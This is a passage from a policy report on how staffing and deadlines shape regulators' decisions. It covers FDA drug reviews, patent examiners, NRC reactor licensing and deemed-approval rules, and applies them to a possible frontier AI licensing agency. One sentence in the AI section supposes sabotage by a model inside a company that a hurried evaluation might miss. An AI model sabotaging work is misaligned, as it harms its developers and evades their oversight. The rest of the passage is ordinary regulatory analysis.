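The study also includes a nearly direct test of overload. In some years the FDA approved few drugs before December and then many at once. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each American drug approved that December had about 10% more adverse reports. This suggests that reviewers become less careful as their backlog grows. But the study measures workload by the number of drugs approved, so a December in which reviewers were lenient for some other reason would also look busy.

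Reports of adverse effects are a poor measure of safety because doctors and patients fail to report many problems, and a popular drug will produce more reports than an equally dangerous one that is rarely used. Cohen and colleagues allowed for the size of the American market and got the same result. They also checked whether the December drugs were unusually novel, or whether companies had timed their applications to fall due in December, and found no sign of either.

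A hurried reviewer may lean towards approving a drug for several reasons. Cohen and colleagues point out that newspapers and politicians judge drug agencies by how many drugs they approve. Patients and companies object to a refusal immediately, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear, and nobody sees the injuries that a refusal prevented. The FDA also approves most applications, so reviewers may start by assuming that they will approve a drug.

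### Whether faster approval was worth the risk

Patients gain when useful drugs arrive earlier, so a somewhat less careful review could still be better for public health. Philipson and colleagues estimated how much later 284 drugs would have reached the market without the 1992 Act, and used the drugs' sales to value the earlier access. They put the benefit at $18 billion to $31 billion, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life.

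They compared this gain with the harm from drugs approved under the Act and later withdrawn. They assumed that the Act caused all of these withdrawals and that the drugs had helped no one, which gave a loss of about 56,000 years of life. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) puts the cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion, depending on the value of a year of life. The benefit is still larger, but if the cost is at the top of that range, the benefit is only slightly larger unless the gain from speed is also near the top of its own range.

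Philipson and colleagues called their figure for harm an extreme upper bound, but it covers only withdrawn drugs. It leaves out harm from drugs that stay on sale with badly written warnings, and the deadline studies suggest that hurried reviewers make this kind of mistake. Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed December approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. That estimate is at least as uncertain, because it treats each reported death as one that the drug caused.

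### Patent examiners with less time

Patents provide a cleaner test because researchers can follow the same reviewer as the time allowed for each application changes. An American patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, and spends about 19 hours on an average application. The Patent Office sets the time according to the technology and the examiner's grade. Each promotion reduces it by roughly 10% to 15%, because senior examiners should be able to work faster. A junior examiner at grade GS-7 traditionally had about 29 hours for an application that a mid-level examiner would have 20 hours to review, and a senior examiner at GS-14 had about 15.

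In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), the economist Michael Frakes and the legal scholar Melissa Wasserman used these promotions as a natural experiment, following individual examiners through several of them. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take the most time to write, and granted more patents. The additional patents were of below-average quality, so it is unlikely that the examiners had just become better at recognising good inventions.

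Comparing examiners with their own earlier records removes permanent differences in how strict they are. The main difficulty is that a promotion changes more than the time allowance. A promoted examiner also has more experience, may need less supervision and, near the top of the scale, can sign off decisions alone. But experience normally builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops on the day of the promotion, so a change in behaviour at that point is more likely to come from the lost time. The authority to sign off alone is a more plausible alternative explanation for changes at late promotions than at early ones.

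The Patent Office's income also affects its decisions. Almost all of its funding comes from fees, and more than half of that fee income comes from patents it has already granted, through charges for issuing them and keeping them in force. In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), Frakes and Wasserman found that the office was more likely to grant the patents that would bring in the most money. These were patents in technologies whose owners usually pay to keep them in force, and patents for large companies, which don't qualify for discounted fees. In *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (2014), they found that when fee income threatened to fall short of costs, the office favoured some technologies by granting more of their applications, processing them faster or both.

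The Patent Office research qualifies the finding that the source of the FDA's funding made little difference. The 2003 FDA study looked only at speed, and a drug company pays its application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The Patent Office earns more when it grants a patent, and the research on it examined its decisions.

Backlogs also encourage leniency because the Patent Office cannot reject an application for good. A refused applicant can pay for another examination or file a related application, which puts the work back in the queue, while granting the patent ends that work. In *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), Frakes and Wasserman found that the office was most inclined to grant too many patents in technologies where applicants often file again.

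Rushing can also cause delay. In *Procrastination in the Workplace* (2016), Frakes and Wasserman found that patent examiners finished nearly half of their first reports immediately before a deadline, and attributed nearly a sixth of the annual growth in the backlog to this habit. The main harm was that hurried reports needed revision in later rounds.

### Comparing the designs

The studies differ in how well they isolate the effect of time pressure, and in whether they can see refusals at all.

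| Study | What changed | Refused applications in the data? | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2003 | Number of drug-centre staff | Yes, as drugs not yet approved | Other improvements at the FDA in the same years |
| Carpenter and colleagues, 2012 | Closeness to an official deadline | No | Drugs approved later had more rounds of review |
| Cohen and colleagues | Time of year | No | Some unmeasured difference in December drugs |
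| Philipson and colleagues | Period before or after the 1992 Act | No | Trends that would have continued anyway |
| Frakes and Wasserman, 2017 | Examiner's time per application | Yes | New authority that comes with promotion |

The patent study provides the most convincing evidence on leniency. It directly measures how much time examiners have, follows the same examiners over time and includes the applications they rejected. But patent examiners work mostly alone on inventions that rarely endanger anyone, so the findings may not apply to a team deciding whether a product could kill people. The drug studies are closer to that situation but have weaker designs. Their most reliable findings are about when approvals happen, because timing can be observed directly, while lower standards have to be inferred from later injuries.

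### What decides between delay and leniency

Before 1992 the FDA could take as long as it liked, and a shortage of reviewers slowed approvals. After 1992 it had to answer by a certain month, so reviewers could no longer delay a difficult case without consequence. This supports the prediction from Carpenter's stopping model that a deadline removes some of the regulator's extra caution. But deadlines cannot be the whole explanation, because the December surge appears in several countries that have no official year-end target.

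Deadlines need not weaken reviews if there are enough staff to meet them. The FDA's new deadlines came with several hundred extra staff, and the overall rate of withdrawals did not measurably change. Keeping the deadlines while cutting staff would be more dangerous. The KalVista case suggests that even then an agency may prefer to be a little late, at least while missing a deadline does not trigger automatic approval.

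Whether overloaded reviewers delay approvals or lower their standards may also depend on which mistakes other people can see. Carpenter and colleagues describe the loss of funding after missed deadlines as "certain, measurable, and quickly enforced", and the damage from bad decisions as slow and uncertain. Bad patents are even harder to notice, since most never reach a court. The evidence of leniency is also strongest for the patent office, which fits this theory, but two agencies are too few to prove it.

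The effort of writing a refusal probably affects overloaded reviewers most directly. A patent examiner has to find the earlier invention, explain why it rules out the new one and answer the applicant's objections, and may then have to repeat the process. In the promotion study, the most laborious kind of rejection became less common when examiners had less time, as one would expect if effort mattered.

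At the FDA, a refusal also takes work, because the letter has to describe each deficiency. But it meets the deadline and leaves the next piece of work to the company. An overloaded drug reviewer can gain time by refusing, whereas an overloaded patent examiner mostly adds to the backlog by refusing. This may be why the evidence of leniency is weaker for drugs. Nobody has tested this explanation properly, because the main studies of rushed drug approvals leave out refusals.

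Delay and leniency can also occur together. A patent application may wait a long time before anyone opens it and then get a hurried examination, because the office limits the hours for each review but not the length of the queue. To show both problems, a regulator would have to report its average time to a decision as well as the hours spent on each review.

### A regulator with a few large applicants

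Mistakes by a frontier AI licensing agency would be dangerous, like the FDA's, but its applications for cheaply modified models would be more like patent applications. If the law let a refused company resubmit a slightly changed model as often as it liked, overloaded evaluators would have the same reason as patent examiners to approve it, which is that approval ends the resubmissions. The agency could weaken that incentive by charging for each resubmission.

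Some errors would be more visible in AI than in drugs. Outsiders attack a new model's safeguards as soon as it is public, so an agency that had approved weak ones might be embarrassed within a week. That risk would encourage evaluators to check safeguards carefully. It would be harder to trace a biological attack, or sabotage by a model inside a company, to a skipped test. If overloaded evaluators behave like overloaded drug reviewers, they will probably become less careful first about the dangers that take longest to appear.

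A missed deadline at an AI agency would be very visible. The Patent Office has thousands of applicants, so it can keep one waiting without attracting much notice. If an AI agency kept OpenAI or Google waiting, the company's customers and allies in Congress would hear about it. A percentage target like the FDA's would also be harder to meet with few applications. If the agency received 24 a year and had to decide 90% of them on time, it could be late on only two, and one difficult model and one staff illness could cause both delays.

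Fees would raise a similar problem. If three or four companies paid most of the agency's budget, losing one would cost it much more than losing a drug company would cost the FDA. The patent evidence suggests that charging the same amount for a refusal as for an approval would be safer than charging companies for the licences they hold. The FDA's experience suggests that Congress should also avoid making the agency's income depend on its speed alone.

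FDA records support the prediction of Carpenter's model that familiar companies get faster approvals. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. They found that big companies had an advantage mainly because reviewers knew them from earlier applications and because the FDA favoured the first drugs for a disease. An overloaded AI agency might rely on that familiarity to save time, and so miss errors if a company it trusted became less careful.

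Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for surges. First, an agency could limit how many approvals it issues in a month, compared with its recent average. This would work poorly for an AI agency, since two rival companies might reasonably be ready in the same week. Second, an agency could review rushed approvals again before they take effect. An AI agency could do this more easily than the FDA, by letting a company release a model to a limited group while evaluators repeated the tests they had hurried.

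Finding out whether such an agency had become lenient would take a long time. Suppose half of its approvals came just before a deadline, and 15% of these went wrong, compared with 5% of the rest, as in the corrected drug study. A researcher would need about 280 approvals for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, which would take nearly 12 years if the agency approved 24 models a year. The agency could find out much sooner by having a second team evaluate a random sample of approved models and counting how often the two teams disagreed. But this would require more evaluators, and an overloaded agency would already be short of them.

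## Nuclear licensing and the stall in US reactor construction

Nuclear power is probably the most common example of a regulator stalling a technology. Companies need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, blames the agency for the industry's decline. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

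The NRC deserves some of the blame because it changed its safety rules while plants were under construction, which made the plants slower and more expensive to build. But orders for new reactors collapsed mainly for other reasons, and there is little evidence that a shortage of reviewers slowed construction.

### How the NRC licenses a reactor

*New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*, a guide from the Washington think tank Third Way, says that 98% of operating American plants got their licences in two steps. The company first applied for a construction permit, then applied for an operating licence when the plant was nearly finished.

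The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes a two-step procedure. At the first step, staff check that the application is complete, review the site, the design, possible accidents and the emergency plans, and write an environmental review. A separate group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its own opinion. The law requires a public hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, and opponents can ask to take part as full parties. At the second step, the company submits its final design and staff review it again, but a hearing takes place only if someone affected by the plant requests one. If the NRC is late at either step, the company has to wait.

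Reactors needed separate approvals for construction and operation, so a company could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion. Local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan, and it closed without ever operating commercially. An AI company would face a similar risk if it needed one licence to train a model and another to release it.

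In 1989 the NRC created an alternative, a combined licence that authorises both construction and operation, provided the finished plant passes inspections and tests listed in the licence. According to NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, the NRC made the change because of fears that a plant could be built and then refused an operating licence. A company can also get a site approved before choosing a reactor, and a manufacturer can get a standard design certified for 15 years. Opponents cannot reopen the site or design questions when a company later applies to build that design on that site.

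Applicants pay for the review by the hour. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* gives the 2026 rate as $337, or $154 for certain work on advanced reactors. A review that took 50,000 hours would cost $16.9 million at the full rate and $7.7 million at the reduced one. Hourly fees are a fairly small part of the NRC's income. The society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) reports that the proposed fees would bring in $189.4 million for specific services and $630.3 million in annual fees, most of it from operating plants.

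Hourly billing gives the NRC less of an incentive to work slowly than it appears to, because Congress sets the agency's budget and annual fees on existing plants cover whatever the hourly fees do not. Extra hours on an application mostly move costs from those plants to the applicant, whose main problem is that it cannot predict the bill.

### Orders and cancellations

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only four in 1975, and the last of that era in 1978. They eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors, including every one ordered after 1973. An older NRC document gives a similar count of about 100 plants that began the licensing process but did not complete it "for various reasons".

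The accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a Pennsylvania reactor's core melted, happened in March 1979. Reactor orders had collapsed four years earlier, so the accident cannot explain that collapse, but it greatly affected the plants that utilities were still building. In 2016 the energy researchers Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published cost histories for 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards took 2.2 times as long to build, at the median, as those licensed before it. Their median construction cost was 2.8 times as high.

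The accident also caused the clearest staff bottleneck in the NRC's history. The agency issued no new operating licences for almost a year, while its experts investigated the accident and wrote new requirements. In 1981 it warned Congress that several plants might be finished before their licences were ready, and Congress let it issue temporary licences before hearings had ended. But this bottleneck affected plants that were almost complete, and it did not cause the cancellations of the mid-1970s.

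### Why utilities stopped building

Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and by less than half that rate afterward. A utility expecting ten years of 7% growth would plan to almost double its supply, but at 2.5% growth it would need only 28% more. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, which needed no NRC permission, in the same period, so slower demand growth is the best explanation for most of the early reactor cancellations.

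Interest rates rose sharply towards the end of the decade. A reactor earns nothing until it runs, so during construction the utility owes interest on everything it has spent so far. The table gives the interest that would build up by the end of construction if a utility borrowed the whole cost and spent it evenly.

| Years to build | Interest rate | Interest, as a share of construction cost |
|---|---|---|
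| 6 | 8% | 27% |
| 6 | 12% | 43% |
| 12 | 8% | 64% |
| 12 | 12% | 113% |

Doubling the construction time adds 37 percentage points and raising the interest rate adds 16, but doing both adds 86. A delay caused by a new safety rule therefore did far more damage when interest rates were high, which makes it hard to divide the blame between regulators and lenders.

The NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept adding requirements during the 1970s and often applied them to plants already under construction. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire rules, and the Three Mile Island accident led to many more. Builders had to redesign systems they had already installed, and sometimes tear them out.

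The energy analyst Charles Komanoff tried to isolate this effect in a 1981 book, *Power Plant Cost Escalation*. He found that inflation-adjusted construction costs rose by 142% for nuclear plants between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants. Coal plants faced the same labour market and had to install new pollution controls, so much of the difference probably came from causes specific to nuclear power. Komanoff attributed it largely to safety problems that came to light as the number of reactors grew. On that view, the new rules were expensive, but many of them fixed real defects.

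Management mattered too, because utilities working under the same rules got very different results. Florida Power & Light built the second reactor at St. Lucie in about six years, from 1977 to 1983, while other reactors of that period took twice as long. In Ohio, the owners of the almost complete Zimmer plant abandoned it as a nuclear project in 1984, after investigators found faulty construction and missing inspection records.

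*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down five decades of American construction costs into their components. It attributes more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, although one would normally expect builders to learn from experience.

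Regulation could still account for part of those soft costs, which include engineers' time spent checking designs, qualifying equipment and documenting inspections. The NRC required much of this work. The study provides clearer evidence on individual components. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the rise. Workers on recent projects were also up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. MIT News summarised the study as finding that safety regulation was one of numerous factors.

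### Comparisons with France, South Korea and China

France built 58 reactors, most of them in the 1970s and 1980s, while American utilities were cancelling theirs. Lovering and colleagues found that French construction costs rose much more slowly than American ones, and that South Korean costs fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. Critics objected that the study left out interest, which is where delays add the most cost, and that the Korean figures came from the industry and were not independently checked.

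In both France and South Korea, one state-backed utility repeatedly built a few standard designs, while the United States had dozens of utilities, several reactor manufacturers and many custom-built plants. French and Korean opponents also had fewer chances to challenge a plant in court. The comparison therefore suggests that reactors can be built more quickly, but it cannot isolate the regulator's effect. Korea's record also includes a serious fraud in which suppliers forged safety certificates for reactor parts. Investigators uncovered it in 2012 and 2013, and the government shut several reactors while the parts were replaced.

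More recent projects provide better comparisons. France began building a new type of reactor at Flamanville in 2007, expecting to finish in about five years, but didn't connect it to the grid until December 2024. The first AP1000, an American design from Westinghouse, took China more than nine years to build at Sanmen, starting in 2009. The first AP1000 in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took a little over ten. These similar construction times suggest that the NRC was not the main cause of Vogtle's delay.

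### Licensed reactors that nobody built

American utilities became interested in building reactors again in the 2000s, and the NRC prepared by expanding its staff from about 3,100 in the middle of the decade to nearly 4,000 in 2010. In January 2017 an NRC web page listed six projects with combined licences: Fermi, Levy, South Texas, Summer, Vogtle and Lee. North Anna and Turkey Point got theirs soon afterwards. The eight projects covered 14 reactors. Companies started building four of the reactors and finished two.

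The other ten reactors had permission to be built, so a slow regulator was no longer stopping them. They went unbuilt mainly because gas had become a cheaper source of electricity. American gas prices fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to less than $3 in 2012, as fracking increased supply. Electricity demand also stopped growing. A faster review might have let a few companies start before gas prices fell, but they would then have been building expensive plants while gas was cheap.

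Two of the four reactors that companies started building were at Summer, in South Carolina, and their owners abandoned them in 2017. *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, puts the loss at nearly $10 billion.

At Vogtle, the NRC took about four years to review the application, from March 2008 to February 2012. At that point the owners planned to start the two reactors in 2016 and 2017, but the reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, and the cost more than doubled from an original $14 billion. Most of the seven-year overrun came from the builders' own problems. Construction began before the detailed design was ready, factory-built sections arrived late or needed repairs, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC also contributed, because its 2009 rule on aircraft impacts made Westinghouse redesign the building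 around the reactor, and some changes during construction needed the agency's approval.

NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, provides stronger evidence that licensing itself is expensive. It says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work, equivalent to about 1,000 people working for a year, preparing its first application for design certification. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished its technical review in August 2020 and issued the certification in January 2023.

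Most of the $500 million went to NuScale's own engineering, testing and paperwork, and a much smaller part went to the NRC's hourly fees. More reviewers might have shortened the three and a half years of technical review, but NuScale would still have had to produce the same amount of evidence. More reviewers also would not have shortened the next two and a half years by much, because the NRC has to go through the formal process of making a regulation to certify a design.

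Certification did not lead to a plant. The group of western utilities that planned to buy the first plant cancelled the project in November 2023, after the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

### Too few staff or demanding rules

A shortage of reviewers makes applications wait, and hiring more reviewers can fix that. Strict rules add work to each application for both the company and the agency, and rule changes make the company redo some of it. All three lengthen the time from application to approval, so the total time alone doesn't show which are responsible.

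Regulatory requirements probably did more than a shortage of reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stall US reactor construction. Costs rose fastest during construction, after the NRC had issued the permits, and much of that increase came from changed requirements and the effort of proving compliance. Companies built almost nothing around 2010, even though the agency had plenty of staff. The main exception is the year after the Three Mile Island accident, when reviewers were stretched partly because they were writing new rules.

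The history of nuclear licensing suggests that the number of evaluators at an AI agency may matter less than what the agency requires companies to prove, and whether it changes those requirements after a company has started training. AI projects are much shorter than nuclear ones, so the rules have less time to change. But an AI company could lose its lead over competitors during a wait of several months that would barely affect a ten-year reactor project. The nuclear record is therefore weak evidence that staffing wouldn't matter in AI.

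### Faster reviews with fewer staff

Congress tried to speed up the NRC with the ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024. The Act lowered hourly fees for advanced reactors. It also let the agency hire people directly, pay them more and award larger bonuses.

The May 2025 executive order went further and told the NRC to set an 18-month limit for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, enforced through caps on hourly fees. *Executive Order 14300*, the State of Oklahoma's summary, notes that the order also told the agency to cut staff.

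The NRC introduced the fee caps on 1 October 2026. According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026, the agency had not yet written the rule that would make the deadlines binding. Under the caps, the NRC loses some fee income if a review is late, but the applicant does not get automatic approval.

Meanwhile, the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In the first nine months of the 2026 financial year, 357 people left and 72 joined. The NRC expected to use about 2,450 full-time staff that year, so it had lost roughly a sixth of its workforce in two years. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September, also found that the agency had barely used its new powers under the ADVANCE Act. It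 had paid $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people, but had not used its authority to hire directly or raise pay.

Reviews nevertheless got faster. The NRC approved construction of three commercial nuclear plants in 2026, after approving none for nearly a decade.

| Plant | Applied | NRC accepted application | Construction approved | Months from acceptance | Has construction started? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
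| Kemmerer, Wyoming (TerraPower) | March 2024 | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 | Yes, in April 2026 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (Tennessee Valley Authority) | May 2025 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 | No date announced |
| Long Mott, Texas (Dow and X-energy) | March 2025 | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 | Dow has not decided whether to build |

The NRC had originally planned to spend 27 months reviewing Kemmerer, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*. It finished Clinch River four months ahead of schedule, as World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency had "delivered on the 18-month schedule" for Long Mott. That schedule runs from the NRC's acceptance of the application, which Dow's subsidiary had filed more than 19 months before the permit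 was issued. The executive order's limit runs from "the first required step in the regulatory process", so whether Long Mott met it depends on whether that step is filing or acceptance.

These times are not directly comparable with Vogtle's four years, which were for a combined licence covering both construction and operation. The three new plants have only construction permits, and their owners must still submit final designs and get operating licences. Clinch River also had an approved site and a design based on an earlier reactor that the NRC had already reviewed.

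Still, the NRC beat its own schedules while losing staff, so it must have become more productive, reduced the work or moved people from elsewhere. It probably did all three. For Kemmerer it used a shorter form of the mandatory hearing. In June 2026 it reorganised itself around new reactors, existing reactors and nuclear materials. At a May hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), a witness or member credited changes to the inspection programme with savings in staff and money. The NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said AI tools were also shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

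World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reported that X-energy's chief executive, Clay Sell, credited the early Long Mott permit to the NRC's work and the reforms Congress had passed over six years. Some of the improvement therefore probably began before the executive order.

The NRC's status report also gives reasons for delays in reviewing eight technical reports from reactor developers. Each review's date had slipped or was missing. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 delayed two reviews, and the shutdown and design changes together delayed a third. For two others, the applicant was busy with different licensing work. Changes during the review delayed one, and the last two were on hold at the developer's request. The NRC doesn't attribute any of the delays to a lack of reviewers, though an agency under pressure to be fast might not want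 to give that reason.

The NRC could still run short of staff. In 2026 it was reviewing new reactors, restarts of closed plants and requests to run old plants for longer, and it expected many applications to increase the output of existing ones. In 2023 GAO reported that the agency had trouble hiring and keeping the people it needed for advanced reactors. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026), which favours faster licensing, recommends that Congress and the NRC adequately staff key offices as well as end mandatory hearings.

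### The dispute over independence and rigour

Congress designed the NRC to be independent of the president, with five commissioners serving fixed terms. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific reason. The next month, E&E News reported that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team had told NRC officials they would be expected to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested.

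The NRC proposed a rule in April 2026 that would create a faster route for such reactors. Senators questioned it at the May hearing, citing the agency's growing workload and staff losses. Nieh replied that there would be no "rubber-stamping" and that every reactor would get a rigorous review, according to FedScoop. At an energy conference in June, he defended the agency's independence but argued that rising demand for power required quicker decisions. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) takes its headline from his remarks.

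The most specific criticism came from Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, who said in December 2025 that the NRC had rushed its safety evaluation of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant. He argued that staff could finish so quickly only by putting off serious questions until TerraPower applied for an operating licence, when it might be too late to fix the design. One of his main concerns was that the plant would lack a conventional reactor's heavy containment building. Nieh called the review rigorous and independent, and the commissioners found that it supported the permit, according to the NRC (2026).

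Two-step licensing normally leaves some questions until later, because a company can apply for a construction permit before finishing the design. This saves time at the first step but brings back the risk that the combined licence was meant to remove. By the second step, TerraPower will have spent heavily on the plant, so the NRC will be under more pressure to approve it.

None of the plants approved under the faster schedules has started operating, so nobody can yet compare their safety with that of older plants. Serious reactor accidents are also so rare that worse reviews might not cause one for decades. A decline in review quality might show up sooner in the number of design problems that reviewers find at the operating-licence stage but could have found at the first step. The operating-licence reviews will also test the smaller workforce, because staff will have to examine complete designs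 of unfamiliar reactors while new construction applications keep arriving.

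## Deadlines that turn an agency's silence into approval

The NRC loses some fee income if it reviews a reactor too slowly, but the company still has to wait for its permit. Other American laws let an applicant go ahead once a deadline passes, so an agency with too few staff ends up permitting things it hasn't finished examining. US chemicals law worked this way until 2016, when Congress reversed the rule. OpenAI has proposed a rule like the old one for tests of frontier models.

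### What a missed deadline can mean

Some shot clocks, like the FDA's deadlines for approving drugs, are only targets, and the law attaches no direct penalty to missing them.

Other deadlines give the applicant grounds to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets a judge compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Judges rarely use this power against an agency that is merely short of staff. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington listed factors for judges to weigh, including any timetable in the statute, the harm from delay and the other work that an order would displace.

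In a 1991 case, the generic drug maker Barr Laboratories sued the FDA for missing a 180-day legal deadline. The appeals court agreed that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to order a decision, because that would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue. An AI agency could make the same argument with just two applicants waiting, since hurrying one would delay the other. Some other appeals courts will enforce a fixed statutory deadline. Even then, a judge can usually order the agency to decide but can't tell it what to decide, so an agency short of evaluators could comply by rejecting the application.

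Under deemed approval, the applicant doesn't need to go to court. A waiting period has much the same effect. The company notifies the agency, waits for a fixed time and may then proceed unless the agency has objected.

Under deemed refusal, an agency's silence counts as a denial instead. Someone who claims compensation from a federal agency under the Federal Tort Claims Act can treat six months without a decision as a final denial and go to court. In France, silence from a public authority generally counted as refusal until a 2013 law made two months of silence count as approval for many applications, while keeping the old rule for many others.

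### Drug trials and mergers

By law, a human trial of a new drug "may begin 30 days after" the FDA receives the company's plans. The agency can prevent this by imposing a clinical hold, but most trials go ahead.

A hold takes little effort to impose. An FDA official can do it by telephone and send the written reasons up to 30 days later, and the agency can also halt a trial that has already started. Once a hold is in place, the company can't proceed until the FDA gives permission. An overloaded reviewer who sees a problem on day 29 can therefore still prevent harm, but if nobody has read the file by then, the trial starts anyway.

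Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If either agency is worried, it can issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies comply. The agency must go to court to block the merger. If it does nothing, the companies may merge, although the government can still sue them afterwards.

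A surge in mergers tested this system in 2021. Companies reported 3,520 deals in that financial year, up from 1,637 the year before, while second requests rose only from 48 to 65. The share of deals that got a close look fell from about 3% to under 2%. The additional deals may have been less worrying on average, but the FTC complained that it couldn't keep up. That August it began warning some companies by letter that its investigation remained open and that they would be merging at their own risk, but the letters didn't extend the deadline.

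Late challenges to some mergers work better than others, because a court can order a company to sell a factory but can't easily separate two merged workforces. A late challenge to an AI model would likewise work better if nobody had yet downloaded its weights.

### Phone masts and dams

Wireless companies need local permission for their masts. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires local governments to decide "within a reasonable period of time", which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined in 2009 as 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for building a new one. If a city missed the deadline, the company could sue, and the court would presume the delay was unreasonable unless the city showed otherwise.

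Arlington and San Antonio, in Texas, argued that the FCC had no authority to set these limits. The Supreme Court ruled against them 6–3 in *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), holding that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even when that law defines the agency's own power. The court abandoned that kind of deference in 2024, so a shot clock for AI reviews would be safer from challenge if Congress wrote it into the statute than if an agency inferred it from vague wording.

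Congress went further for minor changes to existing masts. Under Section 6409 of a 2012 law, a local government "may not deny, and shall approve" a change that doesn't substantially alter the structure's size. The section contains no deadline, but in 2014 the FCC gave local governments 60 days, after which the company can notify them that its application counts as granted. A federal appeals court upheld the rule the next year. Deemed approval takes little authority from local governments here, because they already had no right to refuse a qualifying request. A reviewer only has to check that the change is as small as the company says.

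Section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets states review federally licensed projects, such as dams, that could pollute their waters. A state can certify the project, attach conditions or refuse, and a refusal blocks the federal licence. But if the state doesn't act within a reasonable time, which "shall not exceed one year", it loses that power.

States often found a year too short, so applicants would withdraw their requests and file them again to restart the one-year limit. PacifiCorp, which owned dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon, did this every year for more than a decade, eventually under a formal agreement with the states. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, wanted the licensing to move forward. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the arrangement couldn't extend the limit, and that California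 and Oregon had lost their right to certify.

At the time, 27 of the 43 licence applications before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) were waiting for a state's certification, and four had been pending for over ten years. After the ruling, FERC found that states had lost their say over several other projects. California began refusing certification requests as the one-year deadline approached and inviting the applicants to file again. Later rulings by other appeals courts made it harder to show that a state had colluded in a withdrawal. But a state that relied on an informal extension now risked losing the ability to impose conditions on a dam for the 30 to 50 years of a typical licence.

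### How US chemicals law reversed its default

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. A company could then start production unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023).

EPA often had little evidence to justify acting. The law doesn't require companies to run any particular safety tests before they file, and EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) notes that few notices come with robust test results, so reviewers have to estimate many dangers from the chemical's structure and from similar substances. Under the old law, EPA normally dropped a case if its only concern was a lack of information. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that about 20% of notices received a formal finding before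 2016. The agency dropped the rest from further review, and the companies were free to sell those chemicals.

Congress changed this in June 2016 with the Lautenberg Act. The old text, as shown in a marked-up copy of the law from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, barred anyone from making a new chemical "unless such person submits" a notice 90 days ahead. The new text also requires EPA to review the notice and make one of several findings about the risk before manufacture begins. Depending on the finding, the company can start freely, can start under restrictions, or cannot start.

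EPA still has 90 days for its review, but a missed deadline no longer lets the company proceed. Under the amended U.S. Code (2016), EPA must still make the finding, and it must refund the company's fee unless the company caused the delay.

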